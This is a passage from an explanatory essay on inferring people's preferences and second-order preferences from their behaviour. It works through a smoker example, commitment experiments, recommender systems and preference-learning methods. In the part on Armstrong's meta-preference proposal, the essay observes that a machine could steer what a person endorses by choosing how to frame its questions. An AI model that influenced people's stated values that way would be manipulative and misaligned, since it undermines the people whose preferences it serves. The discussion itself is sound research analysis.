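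They then construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate, because none is a sensible account of anybody. (The proofs are about policies without randomness, so each of the smoker's evenings has to count as a separate situation.)

- She values nothing, and her planner produces her habits regardless. Every action has a reward of 0.
- She is perfectly rational. Whatever she does has a reward of 1, everything else has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the highest score available at that moment. She wanted to smoke on exactly the 90 evenings when she smoked.
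- She is perfectly irrational. Whatever she does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and her planner picks the lowest score.

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure how much harm a machine could do by choosing the wrong pair. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the machine follows. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) on agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward, they show that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

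Suppose the smoker's weekly shopping is worth 1 to her if the machine makes the right decision about cigarettes and −1 if it makes the wrong one. A machine that always buys cigarettes could then have a regret of 2, the largest possible. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whatever she values. If the machine knows nothing about her planner, no rule has a better worst case than the coin toss, even with 100 evenings of data. The theorem covers every possible reward function, though, including ones that nobody has ever had, so it doesn't show that a machine would usually do this badly.

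### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function outputs the person's policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code can construct each degenerate pair from the policy, so these pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

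Reversing a pair is also easy. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a negative planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. If the smoker's true planner and reward function produce her behaviour, so do the negative planner and the opposite reward function. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, but it implies that she wants to avoid everything she actually values.

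Some of this is proved and some is not:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair | Proved for languages in which a few basic operations add little to a program's length |
| A pair and its reverse are about equally simple | Proved on the same condition |
| Any reasonable programming language meets this condition | Argued informally, since there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language |
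| The pair that people would consider correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured, with supporting evidence |

The evidence for the conjecture comes mainly from psychology. People who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered different prices for goods depending on those digits, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. People also differ in what they judge to be rational. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judgements of rationality vary in this way, the correct pair would depend on who was judging, and that information isn't in the person's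 behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that scholars have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, but they accept that this is not proof.

The result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the correct pair were the simplest of all, its reverse would be almost as simple. A small difference in length can still matter. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program, so a gap of ten bits would make one pair about a thousand times as likely as the other. But the theorem does not determine which of the two is shorter, and a program that picks the highest score is no longer than one that picks the lowest.

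Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs survive a penalty for long running times. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs but could still allow combinations of them, such as one in which the smoker values nothing on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

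### Planners that are slightly wrong

In practice, researchers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough to how people actually choose. Skalse and Abate calculate how close it has to be. If the machine assumes noisy rationality, it will correctly infer which policies are best for a person even if her mistakes don't follow the noisy-rationality formula, as long as she tries every action sometimes and takes the best action more often than any other.

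So the machine can tolerate almost any pattern of mistakes by the smoker if, and only if, what she does most often is best for her. Of the three explanations, only the taste explanation meets this condition.

If the machine must rank all policies correctly and not just find the best one, the assumption of noisy rationality tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong but positive value of β. The assumption of a perfect planner tolerates no error, even if the machine only has to find the best policy.

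A mistake about how far someone discounts the future is more serious. Suppose a machine is told that an evening's smoking gives a smoker 3 points of pleasure, and has to infer how much the later harm matters to her. She acts as if smoking were worth 2.2 overall, so she must be subtracting 0.8 for the harm. If she gives later harm a quarter of its full weight, the full harm is 3.2, which is more than the pleasure. If the machine assumes that she gives it three tenths, it will estimate the full harm at about 2.7, which is less. A machine designed to count the harm in full on her behalf would therefore buy cigarettes when it should not. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a wrong conclusion about which policies are best. The same is true of an error about the effects of actions.

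Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in measuring behaviour can go with large errors in the inferred values, but an error that is large on their measure may do little harm. With β at 1, a woman for whom smoking is worth 0.01 more than abstaining smokes on 50.25 per cent of evenings, and one for whom it is worth 0.01 less smokes on 49.75 per cent. No realistic record would distinguish the two women, yet on this measure their values are complete opposites, because it ignores the size of the scores. If the scores are right, neither woman would lose much if her values were mistaken for the other's.

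More recent work confirms that what a machine can learn depends on the planner it assumes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a person who is still learning what she likes ends up noisily rational, which lets them estimate the sizes of her rewards as well as her best action. That assumption would not help if the smoker's craving never weakens, because she would keep making the same mistake.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relaxes the usual assumption that people are equally careful about everything. It gives each feature of the outcome its own β instead of using a single β for all of them. If the smoker never thinks about money when she lights a cigarette, her β for money is close to 0, and her smoking is no evidence of how much she cares about it. A machine with a single β would infer that she doesn't care. The robot in the paper puts its inferences into words, which at least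 lets people see such a gap.

### Supplying the missing assumptions

Inferring preferences from behaviour can still work. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of this method, researchers inferred travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Some predictions are also safe even when the reward function isn't identifiable, because every reward function that fits the data leads to the same prediction. For example, the taste and craving explanations imply the same effect of a price rise on the smoker's habit.

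But route planning is a favourable case for inferring preferences from choices. A traveller has already said where she wants to go, and few people choose their routes compulsively. It is much safer to assume that people mostly do what is best for them there than in a case of addiction, where the purpose of the inference is to test that assumption.

Another reply is that people work out each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a mistake and what someone is really aiming at.

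Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which could be explained in two ways. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. We would normally find out which by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this also relies on normative assumptions.

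But shared assumptions can be wrong. The experiments on the true self found that onlookers tend to think a person's true self wants whatever the onlookers consider good. A machine with the same tendency would treat the smoker's craving as a mistake because its designers disapprove of smoking. It would judge a woman the same way even if she had thought carefully about the risks and smoked because she enjoyed it.

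If people can't do without such assumptions, designers could give them to the machine explicitly. One way is to study the planner in tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes research that uses such tasks to estimate how reliably people choose, or what they believe. In one study, researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that the drivers wanted to avoid obstacles. The smoker's machine could similarly count how often she buys the more expensive of two identical bars of soap to estimate β. It would then have to assume that she chooses cigarettes as she chooses soap, which is false if the craving explanation is right.

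To infer values from choices, economists often fix the value of one action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which researchers set the value of giving up on a story to zero and inferred the value of reading on. This seems reasonable for fiction, but Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly even though its rewards are wrong.

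Suppose the machine assumes that an evening without cigarettes is always worth 0 to the smoker. It will infer that smoking is worth 2.2. But perhaps smoking gives her no pleasure, and an evening without it is worth −2.2 because of withdrawal. Her choices would be the same. If someone offered her a treatment that ended the withdrawal, the machine would advise against it because it would wrongly infer that she would lose the pleasure of smoking.

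Designers who want the machine to choose between taste and craving must specify whether cravings count as part of what a person values. They could reasonably decide that cravings don't count, at least for people who would rather not have them. But applying that rule requires knowing the smoker's second-order preference.

### The willing and the unwilling addict

That preference is even harder to recover. Frankfurt's willing addict is glad of his craving and his unwilling addict hates it, but both always take the drug. Sotala argues that a utility function, which scores options much as a reward function does, is a poor model of human values, using the example of an addict who wishes he had no desire for his drug. In the standard theory, a preference is just a rule that takes a situation and outputs a choice. It has no internal parts, so it can't represent someone in conflict with himself.

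A designer could add the missing part by giving the machine two hypotheses about the smoker, that she is willing or that she is unwilling. By Bayes' rule, after the machine has seen her record,

odds(unwilling : willing) = prior odds × P(record | unwilling) / P(record | willing).

If both kinds of smoker follow the same policy, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A machine that starts out 70 per cent sure that she is unwilling will still be 70 per cent sure however many evenings it observes.

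The 70 per cent figure has to come from another source, such as a survey of other smokers. If the survey is accurate, the machine will be right about seven such smokers in ten, but it will treat all ten alike.

Suppose the machine knew the planner, so that it knew the craving explanation was correct and that the smoker values abstaining by 1 point. It still could not tell whether she wants to lose her craving. A novelist might believe that she would be better off not smoking and still treasure the longing for a cigarette as part of the life she has chosen. The designers could assume that anyone who values abstaining also wants to lose the craving. The machine could then infer the wish from the value, but the inference would rest on the designers' assumption about psychology and not on anything the smoker had done.

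The odds stay fixed only while both kinds of smoker would make every observed choice with the same probability. If the record included a choice where they would differ, such as whether to pay for a treatment that ends the craving, the ratio would no longer be 1 and the machine could start to learn which kind she is.

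## Which behaviour carries evidence about higher-order preferences

Willing and unwilling smokers may smoke equally often but prepare differently for the next evening. An unwilling smoker has a reason to walk home by a street without a tobacconist, while a willing smoker has a reason to keep a spare packet in the drawer. A machine needs to observe choices like these to learn which kind of smoker someone is.

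Economists have mostly studied commitment choices, in which people restrict or penalise their own later options. For example, a student might give her phone to a flatmate until her exams are over.

### Preferring a smaller menu

Someone who always picks what is best for her can't gain by having fewer options, because she can ignore the ones she doesn't want. But a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only fish and salad to one that also serves burgers. He may expect to give in and order the burger, or to resist it with an effort that spoils his dinner.

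Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, made this the basis of a theory. A person first chooses a menu and later chooses an option from it. She has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers part of a menu to the whole of it. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2004), in *Measuring Self-Control*, explain that in this theory the value of a menu A is

V(A) = max [U(x) + T(x)] − max T(x),

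where both maxima run over the options x on the menu. U(x) is how good the option is by her own lights and T(x) is how tempting it is. She takes the option with the highest total, and resisting the most tempting option costs her something.

The smoker's evenings fitted both a taste for smoking and a craving that she would be better off without. With the scores from those two explanations, and a weaker craving added for comparison, the formula gives:

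| | U(smoke) | T(smoke) | What she does if she has cigarettes | Value of having them | Value of not having them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 2.2 | 0 | Smokes | 2.2 | 0 |
| Strong craving | −1 | 3.2 | Smokes | −1 | 0 |
| Weak craving | −1 | 0.6 | Abstains with an effort | −0.6 | 0 |

Abstaining scores 0 on both U and T, and the formula ignores random slips. A woman who smokes from taste would give up 2.2 points to keep cigarettes in the house, while one with the strong craving would give up 1 point to be without them. Her choice between menus can therefore separate two explanations that observing her on any number of evenings could not. This requires assuming that she is not tempted when she chooses the menu and that she foresees what she will do later.

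The theory also assumes that if she combines two menus, she ranks the combined menu no higher than the better one and no lower than the worse one. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that this rules out plausible forms of temptation. A man might refuse wine at one party and cigarettes at another but give in at a party that offers both, so he would rank that party below each of the others.

A preference for the smaller menu resembles Frankfurt's second-order volition, since the person doesn't want her craving to decide what she does, but it doesn't show that she wants to lose the craving. The novelist who treasures her longing for a cigarette might keep none in the house and refuse a treatment that would end the longing. Another woman might want to be rid of her craving but prefer to smoke for as long as it lasts. She would take the treatment and keep her cigarettes. To distinguish the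 two women, a machine would have to offer both the smaller menu and the treatment.

### How often people commit

Ameriks and colleagues asked 1,520 members of an American pension fund to imagine winning ten certificates, each good for a lavish restaurant dinner in the next two years. People stated how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they expected to use. The two numbers differed for just over 30 per cent of them. The researchers then asked whether people would restrict some certificates to the first or second year. Just over 10 per cent expected to end up outside the limits they had chosen, which is the pattern a self-control problem would produce in a record of commitment choices.

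Among people who had not put all ten dinners in one year, almost one in five expected to use fewer certificates in the first year than they thought ideal, while one in eight expected to use more. A machine built to assume that temptation always favours immediate pleasure would misinterpret the larger group's behaviour.

Both measures are somewhat related to behaviour outside the survey. People who expected to use too many certificates early had about 18 per cent less wealth than people without a gap, and those who expected to use too few had about 27 per cent more. The measure based on restrictions also predicted wealth, but it identified only 32 people in that analysis as having a self-control problem.

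Real commitments can be much more popular. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

Some people commit for reasons unrelated to temptation. About 80 per cent of those who restricted some dinner certificates to one year also restricted some to the other. Ameriks and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to plan their dinners and look forward to them, or misunderstood the question. Someone with a self-control problem may also refuse every restriction because she likes to keep her plans flexible.

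*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment that offered 1,248 people real commitment contracts for gym attendance. Many accepted a contract to go more often, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted a contract to go less often, which makes little sense for someone who needs a push to get to the gym. Accepting a contract had little to do with how inconsistent people were over time. Making people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although in theory that awareness is why people want them. Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to noisy valuation and mistaken beliefs.

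Some participants may have accepted both contracts because they didn't like to refuse a researcher. The gym results don't distinguish this explanation from confusion, but it is plausible given how many people waited at an imaginary red light just to follow instructions.

People can also want commitment but choose it badly. John's *When Commitment Fails* describes a savings experiment in which people on low incomes chose their own instalment plan and penalty for missing payments. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. A machine that took a default as proof that someone never wanted to save would be wrong about people who wanted to save but set too low a penalty.

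### Broken plans

Abandoned plans are much more common than commitment contracts. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50 per cent of participants chose a healthy snack when they ordered a week ahead, but only about 20 per cent did when the researchers unexpectedly let them change their order on the day. It looks as if those who switched had a considered preference for the healthy snack and a moment of weakness later.

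Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no inner conflict could produce the same switch. Suppose everyone has an 80 per cent chance of valuing the unhealthy snack 1 point more than the healthy one on the day, and a 20 per cent chance of feeling gorged and valuing it 5 points less. On average, they value the unhealthy snack 0.2 points less (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2), so they order the healthy one in advance. On the day, the four in five who don't feel gorged switch.

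The paper proves a general result for options that lie along a single dimension and people who have one favourite point on it. If researchers know a person's complete earlier ranking of the options, they can rule out that the person is consistent only if the ranking later reverses with certainty. If the smoker plans every morning to abstain and then smokes on 90 evenings out of 100, she could still be consistent, because she kept to the plan on the other ten. She may be learning each afternoon how much a cigarette would be worth to her that evening.

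Such a woman would not pay to remove the option of smoking, because she benefits from deciding late. A commitment is therefore better evidence of conflict than a broken plan. But Strack and Taubinsky note that theories of menu choice assume people are fully aware of their own inconsistency, whereas studies usually find that they are only partly aware of it. Strack and Taubinsky also reanalysed a study of how people divide tedious work between two dates, and found that its data on commitment hardly narrowed the range of time preferences that fitted the data.

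### The cigarette blocker

Suppose the shop that delivers the smoker's groceries sells a cigarette blocker, a setting she can't switch off that refuses all tobacco orders for three months. Every figure in this example is invented. Unwilling addicts buy the blocker with probability 0.30 and willing addicts with probability 0.02. The machine starts with a probability of 0.5 that she is an unwilling addict and 0.5 that she is a willing one.

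If she buys it, the odds become 0.30 to 0.02, or 15 to 1, and the machine's probability that she is unwilling rises to 94 per cent. If she doesn't, the odds become 0.70 to 0.98, and the probability falls only to 42 per cent. A refusal is weak evidence because most unwilling addicts refuse too. They may dislike the fee, want to keep cigarettes for guests, or feel sure that they will stop without help.

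The strength of the evidence depends on who else would buy:

| Situation | Unwilling addicts who buy | Willing addicts who buy | "Unwilling" after a purchase | "Unwilling" after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses alone | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |
| Her doctor watches her choose | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 47% |
| Another 10 per cent of each group buy by mistake | 0.40 | 0.12 | 77% | 41% |

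A willing addict may buy the blocker to avoid a lecture when the doctor is watching, as the model of norm-sensitive choice would predict. The doctor's presence might also influence unwilling addicts. If their purchase rate rose to 0.50, a purchase would imply a 71 per cent probability that the buyer is unwilling. Whether or not unwilling addicts are influenced, the machine needs data on who was present to interpret a purchase.

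Five refusals are barely stronger evidence than one, because someone who believes each month that she is about to stop will refuse each month for the same reason. If the machine treated the five as independent, it would lower the probability that she is unwilling too far, to 16 per cent.

The gym experiment suggests a check for mistakes. The shop could also offer the reverse, a standing order for cigarettes that she can't cancel for three months. If she accepted that too, the machine should give her purchase of the blocker much less weight.

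To estimate the rates of 0.30 and 0.02, researchers would have to study smokers already sorted into willing and unwilling. They can't sort them by whether they bought the blocker, since that would assume the answer, or by how much they smoke, so they would probably have to ask the smokers. Although the purchase is behaviour, what the machine infers from it still depends on an assumption or on somebody's testimony, as we would expect from the results on what choices can identify.

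### Inferring biases along with preferences

Researchers have developed several ways to learn more from behaviour than standard IRL does. An early one, by Evans and colleagues, infers a person's biases and beliefs along with her preferences. Their 2015 algorithm takes as input the path of a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets with restaurants. It returns a joint probability distribution over how much she values each restaurant, what she believes about opening hours, how erratic she is, and how strongly she discounts the future.

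The discounting is hyperbolic: an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Suppose a cigarette brings a smoker 3 points of pleasure and, one step later, 4 points of harm, and k is 1. When she is outside the tobacco shop, smoking is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1, so she goes in. Three steps earlier it is worth 3/4 − 4/5 = −0.05, so she prefers not to smoke. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she does not foresee this change. She takes her usual route home past the shop and ends up going in. A sophisticated person foresees the change and takes another street if the detour is short enough.

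Both routes give information that a count of cigarettes leaves out. A sophisticated smoker's detour is a small commitment choice, and the algorithm can explain it by inferring that the harm of smoking outweighs the pleasure. But it could also attribute the detour to erratic choice, or to a false belief that a shop she likes on the other street is open.

Evans and colleagues tested their algorithm against human judgement. After seeing the simulated person favour a vegetarian café, 120 people thought temptation best explained a later stop at a doughnut shop. People who saw the same kind of route without this background more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. In the case where the algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the less-chosen café was the favourite, 54 per cent of 50 people agreed. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so opinion may have been evenly split.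 Agreement with onlookers is also a doubtful standard for preferences, because onlookers tend to assume that people want what the onlookers themselves approve of.

The method recovers only first-order preferences and a bias. It gives the harm to the smoker full weight because its designers classed steep discounting as an error. It has no variable for whether she minds discounting steeply or wants to stop being tempted by the shop.

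### Watching someone who is still learning

A person's behaviour also changes as she learns what she likes, and this change can reveal her preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives the example of a choice between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. The actions could be pressing one of two buttons on a vending machine, each of which delivers one fruit or the other at random. If she knows that the buttons make no difference, her choice of button reveals nothing about which fruit she prefers. But if she doesn't know this, gets an apple, and presses the same button again, she has shown that she likes apples.

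In simulations, an observer who modelled the learning could sometimes infer more from a learner than from a person with settled habits. An observer who wrongly assumed settled habits learned almost nothing. This observer started by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4 per cent, and after 181 runs through a small grid gave the true one barely more than that. Observers who modelled the learning but got its details wrong did much better than those who ignored it.

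The 2026 work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues gives theoretical guarantees instead of simulations. An observer watches a learner's sequence of actions and revises an estimate of her rewards at each step. When the observer can assume only that her average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero, it can find her best action by predicting that her latest action is best. It cannot learn the sizes of her rewards, because someone who takes the same bus every day may love that bus or may think all the buses equally good.

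Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error in those sizes for a learner who becomes noisily rational. The error depends on how rarely she picks her least favourite option. They leave open two conjectures about whether an algorithm could also achieve a good guarantee for predicting her choice probabilities. They have not tested the methods on people.

Either approach would misinterpret an attempt to quit. Suppose the smoker's ten smoke-free evenings were the first ten of January. Both models assume that her rewards stay fixed and that her behaviour changes as she learns what they are. They would therefore infer that she had tried abstaining, found it disappointing and gone back to what she liked. Because the models recover only first-order rewards, they cannot represent someone who knows what she likes and wishes she liked something else.

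### Learning weights on values

Another line of work replaces the single reward with several named values, such as health and pleasure. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of values and learn two things from demonstrations and comparisons. The first is a grounding, which specifies how well each action serves each value. The other is a person's value system, a set of weights on the values. Her reward for an action is the weighted sum

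R(a) = w₁R₁(a) + w₂R₂(a) + …

They tried the method on two simulated problems, firefighting and choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the road problem, the values were correlated, which made their weights harder to learn. If the healthiest route is usually also the prettiest, a cyclist who always takes it could care about either health or scenery.

The method is meant for agents who act mainly on their values, and the smoker may not be one. If smoking is assumed to serve pleasure and abstaining to serve health, her 90 evenings of smoking imply that she gives pleasure a heavy weight, even if she smokes because of a craving and gets little pleasure from it.

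Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the method to whole populations in a companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They warn that rewards learned from behaviour may identify the best course of action but fail to rank the others. Their algorithm therefore learns from each person's comparisons of pairs of behaviours, both overall and by each value separately. It then sorts people into groups and gives each group one set of weights and a matching policy. They tested it in two artificial environments with simulated people.

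The algorithm relies on people nearly agreeing about what each value means, though not about how much it matters. Grouping people also loses detail. If the smoker ranks evenings much as contented smokers do, the algorithm may put her in their group, and it will then use the group's weights instead of hers.

Despite the name, a value system in this sense is a first-order preference. A weight of 0.7 on pleasure describes how someone trades pleasure against health, but not whether she wishes the weight were 0.4. Designers could get closer to learning that wish by adding cravings to the descriptions people compare. The smoker could then choose between a month in which she craves cigarettes and smokes and a month in which she does neither. But the algorithm would learn about her wish from her answers, and only because the designers had included cravings.

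### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that never come up in their behaviour. An observer can be confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although nobody has seen him deal with one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), which gives this example, proposes that a machine should infer such values from other values it already knows the person has. In this case, it could infer that the stranger would not want the scorpion because he wants to stay healthy and scorpions are bad for his health.

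The proposal represents a person's beliefs about causes as a network. The value of an outcome o is its value in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

If Miriam gets a flu jab, for example, a machine can infer that she values vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function would record only that she likes being vaccinated.

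This approach can produce a second-order preference, though de Font-Reaulx doesn't use it that way. Let o be the smoker having the craving. On the craving explanation, smoking is worth −1 to her, and she smokes on 90 per cent of evenings with the craving but would smoke on only 27 per cent without it. If she knows these figures, the impact of the craving is −0.90 − (−0.27) = −0.63 per evening. The machine can infer that she would rather not have the craving, even if she has never said so.

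The inference requires knowing that smoking is worth −1 to her, and her behaviour in the evenings doesn't identify that value. It also leaves out r(o), what the craving is worth to her in itself. If the novelist values her longing at 1, the total is +0.37 and she wants to keep the longing. So the method can recover a wish that serves a further end, such as health, but not one that a person holds for its own sake.

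De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula for the proposal but reports no experiment. The proposal also leaves questions open, such as how a machine should treat a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The machine could work out what he would want if his beliefs were accurate, but it would still have to decide whether to serve that preference or his current one.

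### What a feed learns from its users

Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see next on a social media feed, infer preferences from behaviour for billions of users. Brown quotes a simplified version, by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, of the score such a system gives each item:

Value = P(like) + 3 P(comment) + 10 P(share) + 4 (expected viewing time) − 6 P(fake account) − 7 P(low-quality news) − 10 P(clickbait).

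The system estimates most of these quantities from what similar users did with similar items. The last three terms lower the score of material the platform considers bad. They reflect the platform's standards for everyone, not any particular user's wish to be less drawn to such material.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modelled what goes wrong when a well-meaning platform relies on engagement. Their user has an impulsive side, which keeps watching whenever the next item is tempting enough, and a considered side, which weighs the time against other things she could do. A tempting feed can produce long sessions that are worth little to her. If the platform makes the feed more tempting still, engagement may rise until her considered side decides to quit the platform. In such a model, the length of a session is poor evidence of what she values, and her decision to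 open the app is better evidence if she makes it calmly.

The model describes a conflict between two ways of choosing, which is not in itself a second-order preference. A user could regret her long sessions only because she lost sleep, and have no view on whether she should find the videos tempting.

Brown objects that recommenders can't track second-order preferences because they rely mainly on behavioural data, from which such preferences cannot be inferred. If someone skips one video and stops at another for twelve seconds, the system records twelve seconds whether he enjoyed the video, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or looked up because his wife was talking to him.

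The conclusion seems right for clicks and viewing time, but it is too strong as a claim about behaviour in general. The phone experiment that Brown cites is a counterexample, because setting a binding limit on one's own screen time is behaviour that an app could record as easily as a click.

When a commitment is free and most people accept it, accepting it is weaker evidence than refusing it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all users are unhappy with how much they want to use their phones. If 95 per cent of them and 61 per cent of the other users set a limit, the overall rate is 78 per cent, as in the experiment. Setting a limit would then raise the probability that a user is unhappy from 50 to only 61 per cent, while declining would lower it to 11 per cent. For the cigarette blocker, which cost money and which few people bought, buying was stronger evidence than not buying.

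A time limit also doesn't show which videos a user wishes she didn't want to watch. Blocking a channel is more specific, and it is also a commitment choice because it removes options she would have had later. Many people block channels that simply bore them, but boredom is an unlikely reason if a user watched nearly every video on a celebrity gossip channel to the end and then blocked it. Combined with the block, her viewing time would then help measure how strong a pull she decided to resist. The platform would still have to consider whether she blocked the channel because someone else, such as a new boyfriend, might see what she watched.

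## Asking people what they endorse, and how asking changes the answer

Researchers can't interpret a smoker's purchase of a cigarette blocker without asking some smokers how they feel about their craving. A machine could skip the inference and ask the smoker herself. Suppose it asks her every Sunday whether she wishes she did not want to smoke. It must then decide how much her answer should affect what it buys, and find out whether being asked has influenced what she says.

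### Subtracting what a person disowns

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that any values fit any behaviour, also proposed a rule for combining what people do with what they endorse. In his essay *Learning (meta-)preferences*, the machine starts from the reward function that a person's choices seem to reveal and subtracts a bias:

R = R_r − B.

R_r is the revealed reward, B is the bias, and R is what the machine should serve. Something counts as a bias only if the person herself regards it as one. She may object to an influence on her decisions, such as prejudice or worry, or she may want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency from day to day.

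The smoker's choices give smoking a lead of 2.2 over abstaining. If she says that her craving is an influence she would rather not have, the machine should subtract its effect. Her answer doesn't show how much to subtract, but her behaviour might. If she smokes on only 27 per cent of evenings once nicotine patches remove the craving, the lead falls to −1. B is then 3.2, R is −1, and the machine stops buying cigarettes. The patches alone could not show whether the craving was part of what she values, but her answer does.

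When preferences of different orders conflict, the higher-order one overrides the lower. A writer might wish he procrastinated less but also believe that some of his procrastination helps his imagination. His third-order preference for imagination would then cancel part of his second-order wish. Armstrong stops at the fourth order, because continuing forever might not produce a settled answer.

Armstrong acknowledges several weaknesses. He would like to weigh preferences of different orders against each other but doesn't know how, so he lets the higher one win outright. This brings back the problem of the cellist, whose faint wish that she loved accountancy would override her lower-order preferences. People also know their own higher-order preferences only imperfectly. And because human choices are inconsistent, a machine that has to fit a reward function to them may infer absurd influences,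 which the person then has to disown. In Armstrong's example, someone objects that the position of Venus has no effect on her smoking.

The most serious weakness is that a machine can influence what people endorse by choosing what to ask. Suppose it asks the smoker, "Do you want a tobacco company to decide how you spend your evenings?" She says no, so the craving counts as a bias and R is −1. If it asks instead, "Do you want to lose the best part of your day?", she may also say no, in which case the craving is not a bias, B is 0, and R is 2.2. Armstrong therefore wants the machine to be cautious and keep to the higher-order preferences that people feel most strongly about.

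### Choices a person would repeat

Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, uses people's answers more cautiously. He calls a choice confirmed if the person would now want herself to make it again, given the same options in the same circumstances.

Ferreira's example is Norah, who picks an apple when she orders a snack a week ahead and a Snickers bar when she chooses on the day. An observer who trusts only choices that never vary can't say which is better for her, while one who trusts only deliberate choices will say the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah afterwards whether she would want to repeat each choice. If she would want to repeat the Snickers but not the apple, the Snickers is better for her by her own present judgement. So his method doesn't automatically favour the prudent option.

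Ferreira's method doesn't settle whether smoking or abstaining is better for someone who smokes but says she would want herself not to. Her choices favour smoking and her answer favours abstaining, so he thinks an observer should remain agnostic. Under Armstrong's rule, her answer would take priority over her choices. Ferreira would still let people smoke, and would offer free consultations with doctors to those who want to stop. The grocery machine could likewise buy the cigarettes she orders and offer her nicotine patches.

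Ferreira takes the form of his question from a 2012 study by Benjamin and colleagues. They gave 929 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job that allows more sleep and one that pays more. For each choice, people said which option they thought they would choose, and then which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28 per cent of 7,302 cases. Asking one question straight after the other may have encouraged people to look for a difference.

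Ferreira regards answers to the second question as an observable measure of second-order desires. The answers come close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions, because they concern which desires a person wants to act on. Like commitment choices, they don't show whether the person also wants to lose the desire she would rather not act on.

### Helping people reflect

Someone who has never thought about a question may need help to answer it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that provides this help through conversation:

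1. The user looks at a few examples of an agent's behaviour and explains whether each one fits a value such as respect.
2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others she could consider.
3. She replies, and may revise her earlier judgements.
4. The system shows her the example it is least sure about, and she judges that one too.
5. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

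Blair and colleagues tested the system, which ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model, in two small studies. In one, 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully as it collected apples and rubbish from orchards, some of which belonged to others. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk. Each participant then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted labels it had not seen.

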